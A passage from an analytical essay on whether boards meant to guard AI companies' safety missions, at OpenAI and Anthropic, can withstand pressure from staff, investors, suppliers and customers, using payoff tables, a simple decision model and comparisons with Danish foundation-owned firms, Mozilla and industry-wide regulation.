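Now suppose the company had guaranteed the sale in advance, including for people who leave, and the supplier were barred from hiring the company's staff for 90 days. Assume for now that a court would uphold the bar.

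| What happens | Without agreements | With a guaranteed sale and a 90-day bar |
|---|---|---|
| The dismissal stands and she stays | $200,000 on average | $2 million |
| She leaves for the supplier | $2 million in its shares | $2 million from the sale, but no job there until day 91 |
| The chief executive returns | $2 million | $2 million |

Without the agreements, the engineer is far better off if the revolt succeeds, and nearly as well off if it fails and she has to move, so signing makes sense even if she thinks the directors were right. With the agreements, she gets her $2 million in every case and can decide based on what she thinks of the dismissal. The supplier also can't hire her team on Monday. If she resigns, she has to live on her savings for three months or look for work elsewhere.

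The directors would have time to finish an inquiry and explain themselves. But some of the 950 would still be angry, and neither agreement obliges anyone to work. The sale also pays out on day 30, two months before the bar ends, so by day 91 the staff would have their money and be free to leave. A retention payment of $500,000 each on day 180 would give them a reason to stay longer, and would cost $475 million for all 950.

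Competitors have signed no such agreement and could start recruiting on the first day. In 2023 Salesforce offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay, including equity, and extended the offer to employees on American work visas (Jones, 2023, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*). Leaders at other AI companies advertised jobs. Visa holders would be especially likely to accept, because many have only about 60 days to find a new employer after leaving a job and could not wait for the supplier's 90 days to end. The dismissed chief executive could also found a new company, as Nadella feared Altman would.

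A board could close this gap only by getting all the leading AI companies to promise not to hire its staff, which would be close to a textbook antitrust crime. Retention pay would not close it, because a competitor could compensate departing staff for what they lose. Covering $500,000 each for 50 people would cost $25 million, which is very little for a large technology company. The competitor would pick the people who know how to train the leading models, so the company could keep 950 of its 1,000 employees and still be unable to build its next model.

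## Whether any measure can offset commercial dependence

Each agreement with staff or a supplier restrains only one group of outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic now depend on many such groups, and for far larger sums than OpenAI did in 2023. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, published the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who "actually gets to say no" when commercial pressure and safety conflict. The answer depends partly on how much money each company needs, from whom, and how soon.

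### What the two companies need from others

OpenAI still spends far more than it earns. Zitron reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, using audited accounts, that the company had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. About half of those costs, $17.2 billion, were charges from Microsoft.

Investors cover the difference. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and in November it raised another $11 billion at a valuation of about $1.25 trillion, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, the company cut its target for the round from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it expected. If the Foundation's board fell out with management this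 winter, it would do so while OpenAI was raising money from private investors and preparing for its IPO.

OpenAI has also promised to buy more than $665 billion of chips and data centre capacity, according to a July estimate that Deutscher cites. That is about 13 times its annualised revenue at the end of September. In a letter to the company, Senator Elizabeth Warren used an older figure of roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years. The two estimates may count different things, since announced partnerships often include purchases that depend on later decisions.

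Anthropic is in a stronger position. Anthropic (2026) announced that its stock market listing on 19 November raised about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company. It also privately sold $26.0 billion of Class N shares, which carry almost no votes, to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

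Anthropic has committed to pay suppliers about as much as OpenAI has. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave a lower total, and Mowshowitz put it at roughly $800 billion. The totals probably differ because some contracts set minimum payments, while others set maximums or can end early.

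The firmest part of Anthropic's commercial dependence is $276.2 billion in minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic must pay this money even if it doesn't use the computers. It can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

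Even so, Anthropic could probably afford a long delay. By Mowshowitz's count it had $131 billion on hand before the listing, and the listing would bring the total to nearly $250 billion. The three minimums come to about $37 billion a year if spread evenly over the remaining terms, so this cash would cover them for more than six years with no revenue. Salaries, chip leases and payments to other suppliers would shorten that a good deal. But a six-month delay to one model would not bankrupt the company, and its trustees should be sceptical of anyone who tells them it would.

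Suppliers could still withdraw capacity or defer funding. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which also develops competing models, has agreed to provide Anthropic with capacity that will cost about $3.1 billion a month. From early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Google agreed in March to lend or invest up to $20 billion more, but Zinner notes that Google can defer some of this money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. If the board held back a profitable model, Anthropic might therefore lose some financing as well as the sales.

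Customers have even fewer obligations. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn reported that many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Businesses also supply most of OpenAI's revenue (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, the company's customers were contacting competitors within days.

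### When a board should hold firm

Suppose directors have made a decision and staff, managers or partners are resisting it. If the directors hold firm, the company either survives with the decision in force or collapses. Directors who care only about the mission should hold firm if

q × S + (1 − q) × C > B

Here q is the chance that the company survives the revolt. S is the value to the mission if it survives, C is the value if it collapses, and B is the value of backing down. If S is larger than C, the condition is the same as q > (B − C) / (S − C).

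These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Let S be 100 and B be 60, because a board that gives in usually keeps some influence. Let C be only 10, because after a collapse the staff would probably continue the work at a company with no mission-guarding board. Then q must exceed 50/90, or about 0.56. If the board had kept the model weights and other assets out of management's control, a departing team would have to rebuild them, which might raise C to 30. Then q need only exceed 30/70, or about 0.43. Backing down is worth 60 in both cases, so directors who put q at 0.5 should back down in the first, where holding firm is worth 55, and hold firm in the second, where it is worth 65.

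| Measure | What it mainly changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Information rights, analysts | The board's estimates of all four terms | Directors make fewer mistakes about the danger and about their support |
| Independent lawyers | q and B | A fuller explanation wins support, and a negotiator gets better terms |
| Secure seats | B | Directors who compromise can stay and keep watching |
| Release veto | q | Staff have less reason to revolt over a delay than over a dismissal |
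| Attorneys general | S | A court can make the company carry out the decision |
| Assets held apart | C | The work cannot continue elsewhere at once |
| Succession plan | q | Someone is ready to run the company |
| Agreements with staff and partners | q, and sometimes C | Leaving pays less, and partners are slower to help |

In November 2023 the directors had reason to think q was very low. If they put it at 0.1, holding firm would have made sense only if C exceeded about 56, and no realistic lock on the company's assets would have raised C that high. They may have been too pessimistic, since several employees later called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff. Toner reportedly held that OpenAI's collapse would be consistent with the mission, which comes close to putting C above B. If C is above B, the board should hold firm however poor its chances.

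If a measure gets the board better terms for giving in, the board will fight less often. If secure seats and a good negotiator raised B from 60 to 70, q would have to exceed 0.67 instead of 0.56 for fighting to be the better choice. This is no argument against such measures, because they leave the mission better off when the board has to give in.

The terms also affect one another. Freezing the company's newest AI system might anger employees who would otherwise have stayed, which lowers q. But employees who know that the board can tolerate a collapse will think harder before threatening one. The model leaves out this bargaining and also the next dispute, in which the threats of a board that has already backed down once will be less credible.

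### Danish companies owned by foundations

Some owners have held to a purpose for decades while their companies sold shares and competed in ordinary markets. The best-studied examples are in Denmark, where foundations control the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk, and Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. A founder typically gives the foundation shares with a majority of the votes, and the foundation's charter requires it to keep control.

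*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than others. Supporters of the model often cite this line of research for the claim that about 60% of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies. Part of that gap must come from selection, since founders seldom set up a foundation to own a failing business. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that listed Danish companies with foundation owners performed at least as well as the rest.

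The Novo Nordisk Foundation recently showed that a foundation can enforce an unpopular decision. It has about 77% of Novo Nordisk's votes but only about 28% of its shares. In 2025, after the share price had fallen by more than half, the company replaced its chief executive. That autumn the foundation demanded a faster change of directors than the board wanted. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair took over as chair of the board. Investors complained, but the company kept running and the foundation's decision stood.

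The foundation, however, wanted Novo Nordisk to compete harder, as did many shareholders. It did not ask anyone to give up profits for safety. The company also needed little outside money. In 2024 it made a net profit of about 101 billion kroner on sales of 290 billion, whereas OpenAI's costs in 2025 were more than twice its revenue. Novo Nordisk's patents and factories also stay with the company when people leave. In the model's terms, the company had a high q before anyone designed a governance measure.

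Carlsberg did need outside capital. Its foundation originally had to own more than half of the shares, which limited how many new ones Carlsberg could sell. In 2007 the foundation changed its charter so that it could own as little as a quarter of the shares if it kept 51% of the votes. The next year Carlsberg sold about 30 billion kroner of new shares to help pay for its part of the takeover of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint directors is similarly separate from its stake, but this protects formal control, which OpenAI's board always had.

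*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) studied 113 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008. Companies did better economically when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management and board. OpenAI's foundation and company boards have nearly the same members. The finding undercuts the idea that a foundation has to share directors with its company to govern it well. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's overlap weakens the mission, because the study measured economic results and not loyalty to a charitable purpose.

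### Mozilla and its payments from Google

Mozilla looks more like an AI company because it depends on one powerful partner. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser, and Google pays that company to be Firefox's default search engine. In 2025 Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that Firefox brought in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85% of this came from Google. Google therefore supplied roughly three-quarters of Mozilla's revenue. Muhlheim warned that losing the payments could put Firefox out of business.

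Google also makes Chrome, Firefox's largest competitor. Mozilla has still kept some freedom to pursue its mission. In 2019, for example, it began blocking many advertising trackers by default, although Google earns most of its money from advertising.

Mozilla has also used a contract to leave a partner. In 2014 it made Yahoo its default search engine in the United States. Recode reported in 2016 that the contract let Mozilla leave and still collect $375 million a year until 2019 if Yahoo was sold to a buyer Mozilla found unacceptable. Verizon bought Yahoo in 2017, and Mozilla left that November. It recorded about $338 million from the legal dispute that followed in its 2019 accounts. A mission-guarding board would need a similar clause from a cloud supplier, and Mozilla, a company owned by a nonprofit, got one from a partner that badly wanted the deal. But Mozilla went straight back to Google,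 so the clause let it change partners without making it less dependent.

Mozilla is a poor guide to an AI company in other ways. It needs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while an AI company needs tens of billions. Its code is public, so an employee who leaves takes nothing that a competitor couldn't already read. Google probably also benefits from having an independent browser to point to in antitrust cases. Mozilla has kept its purpose better than its influence. Firefox had roughly 30% of the browser market around 2010 and now has a few percent. An AI company that stayed cautious but shrank that much would have little say in how others build the technology.

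Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit governance at Tufts University, suggests *The Philadelphia Inquirer* as another model. The nonprofit Lenfest Institute owns the newspaper, which became a public benefit corporation in 2016 and can take investment without giving up its local purpose. But a newspaper differs from an AI company in that its reporters can't take their work to a company like Microsoft, and donors can cover a meaningful part of its costs.

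### The case for combining measures

Measures that fail separately may work together. The board in the earlier example had a 0.1 chance (q) of surviving a revolt, with C at 10 and B at 60. If a committed successor, a guaranteed share sale and a supply agreement raise q to 0.35, holding firm is worth 41.5, and the board should still back down. If the board only keeps assets apart, raising C to 40, holding firm is worth 46, which is also too little. With both changes it is worth 61, just above B, so the board should hold firm. A board that tried one measure at a time might wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

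Legal backing makes the combination harder to undo, because directors under pressure can't repeal an agreement with an attorney general. The Danish foundations also rely on charters that their boards can't freely rewrite and on supervision by a state authority.

The main objection to these protections is that investors will bargain them away long before a crisis. A company that raises money every year has to defend its structure in each round. Ebrahim recounts that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional for-profit.

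Later events partly support the reformers, though. The nonprofit kept control of the business, and SoftBank still completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring, so investors had asked for more than they needed to go ahead. But they did get the profit caps and most of the nonprofit's claim on AGI removed, so the law protected the nonprofit's control better than it protected those other terms.

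### The case that capital and talent decide

Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, drew a more pessimistic conclusion within weeks of Altman's return. One lesson in his *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) was that even an inventive structure will struggle to contain the profit motive. Another was that a company serious about a social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives" (quoted in Board Agenda, 2023).

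Tallarita borrowed the term "amoral drift" for this problem from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a company is worth $95 billion when it behaves responsibly and $100 billion when it doesn't. A buyer who cares only about money can offer $97 billion. Each small shareholder may prefer the responsible company but sells for the extra money, knowing that refusing would hardly affect the result. The company can therefore end up behaving worse even if nobody wants it to.

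Nobody can buy control of OpenAI or Anthropic in this way, because the Foundation and the trust hold special shares. The drift would have to come through funding and hiring. Investors can put their next round of funding into a company with fewer restraints, and engineers can take a better offer elsewhere. Special shares give a board no power over either group. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes Altman's return as CEO to an investor that was also OpenAI's supplier and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace.

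Anthropic's listing is the best evidence that a mission-guarding board does not by itself deter investors. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that a trust with no financial interest would choose most of the directors and that the company might sacrifice profits. Investors still bought the shares at a price above the expected range.

But the price also reflects what investors expect the trust to do, and they may have bought the shares expecting it to do very little. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The trust has never publicly blocked anything, and on Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees could overrule it. The first costly decision by the trust's directors would be a much better test than the listing was.

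Employees are less predictable than investors. In 2023, OpenAI's engineers sided with Altman and with their own financial interest in a share sale, but some researchers choose an employer because it takes safety seriously. If enough researchers with scarce skills felt that way, Tallarita's argument would work in the board's favour, because a company that ignored its trustees would lose those researchers.

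### The danger of a board that is wrong

Fried and Reiter worry that if a board succeeds, "self-appointed individuals" will decide how much of the investors' profit to give up. On this view, commercial dependence is useful because it forces those individuals to persuade someone else.

In the model, holding assets apart can help such a board stand by a bad decision as well as a good one. Suppose the directors misunderstand the evidence and believe S is 100 when it is really 50. With q at 0.5, C at 30 and B at 60, they value holding firm at 65 and go ahead. Its actual value is 40, so the mission would have been 20 better off if they had backed down. Without assets held apart, C would have been 10, and the same directors would have valued holding firm at 55 and backed down.

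The weak point in this argument is that commercial pressure does not favor good decisions. Staff and investors resist decisions that cost them money, whether wise or foolish, and accept a reckless release that raises the share price. A check on trustees ought to come from people who will ask whether the trustees are right about the danger. Outside evaluators, a court or an attorney general could do that, though any of them could be wrong.

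Some mistakes by directors are also easier to reverse than others. A company can end a delay or a chief executive's paid leave much more easily than it can reassemble a research team that has left. It would make sense to give directors a great deal of independence over reversible decisions, and to require a second opinion before they let the company collapse.

### Rules that bind every company

Boards come under pressure largely because a competitor can continue any work they stop. A law that applied to all the leading developers would remove much of that pressure. If no company could release a certain kind of model without an independent test, staff who left in protest would face the same rule at their next employer, and investors would gain nothing by moving their money to a competitor.

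In the model, such a law might raise C from 10 to 50, because the work could no longer move to a less careful company. A q above 0.20 would then be enough to justify a fight by the board. The law would also limit the damage if the board gave in, which might raise B from 60 to 70 and the threshold to 0.40. The board would then be less likely to fight, but its choice would matter less.

Novo Nordisk already works under rules of this kind. It can't sell a new drug in the United States or Europe until regulators approve it, and neither can its competitor Eli Lilly. Its foundation therefore never has to decide whether to hold back an untested drug and lose the market to competitors who sell theirs. These rules may explain more of the company's success in combining profit with a public purpose than its ownership does.

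Both AI companies favour limits that would apply to everyone. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. In November Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for limits across the industry. These statements may well be sincere, but they require little sacrifice as long as nobody expects industry-wide limits to be adopted.

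The main difficulty with relying on regulation alone is that it would need agreement among competing governments, and the companies' models are improving much faster than most legislatures work. A regulator would also depend on someone inside each company to report trouble. OpenAI's own leaders missed the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in, and an outside official would hardly have done better. A board with good access could pass what it learned to the regulator. It could also deal with dangers the rules had not foreseen, although on those it would again be acting without its competitors.

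### Whether alarmed staff would support a board

In 2023 staff were the board's most effective opponents, but three years later some staff seem to want more restraint than their managers do. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees thought the companies should stop training new models. Researchers and employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

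The companies' replies were fairly conciliatory. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

If most employees felt this way, a mission-guarding board would have a much higher q. A chief executive can't threaten a walkout if the staff agree with the directors. Alarmed engineers could also tell the SSC or the trustees which model to worry about, and they could refuse to help managers get around an order.

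However, two dozen sources are a small sample next to the hundreds who signed the letter in 2023. The companies employ thousands of people, some of the sources were outsiders, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. An employee who fears a particular model also doesn't necessarily support a board. They might welcome a six-month delay and still oppose dismissing a chief executive who had agreed to it.

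Employees also have more money at stake than most of them had in 2023. Suppose an Anthropic engineer holds 50,000 shares, worth $4.15 million at the offer price. If the trust's directors blocked a model and the shares fell by 20%, the engineer would lose $830,000. Some people would accept that loss for safety, but a board shouldn't assume that most would. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes tension at the company between people drawn by its mission and those looking forward to the listing, and a bitter split with the safety movement that helped create the company. If the employees most worried about safety leave, those who remain will be less likely to support a costly decision.

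Staff are therefore more likely to back a veto, which many of them may already want, than a dismissal. Before a disputed release, the SSC or the trustees could have an outside firm survey the technical staff anonymously on whether they think the model is ready. The results would give directors a rough idea of q before they committed themselves. Executives would also find it harder to claim that staff opposed a delay if 60% of staff had just asked for one.

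Employees may have a more formal role at Anthropic. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders need employees' votes to overrule the trust, worried employees could protect the trustees by voting no. The Class E shares, which could help managers defeat the trustees in one dispute, would then protect the trustees in another. But employees can vote sensibly only if they know why the trustees acted, and the recent dismissals at OpenAI have given safety researchers a reason to be careful about whom they talk to.
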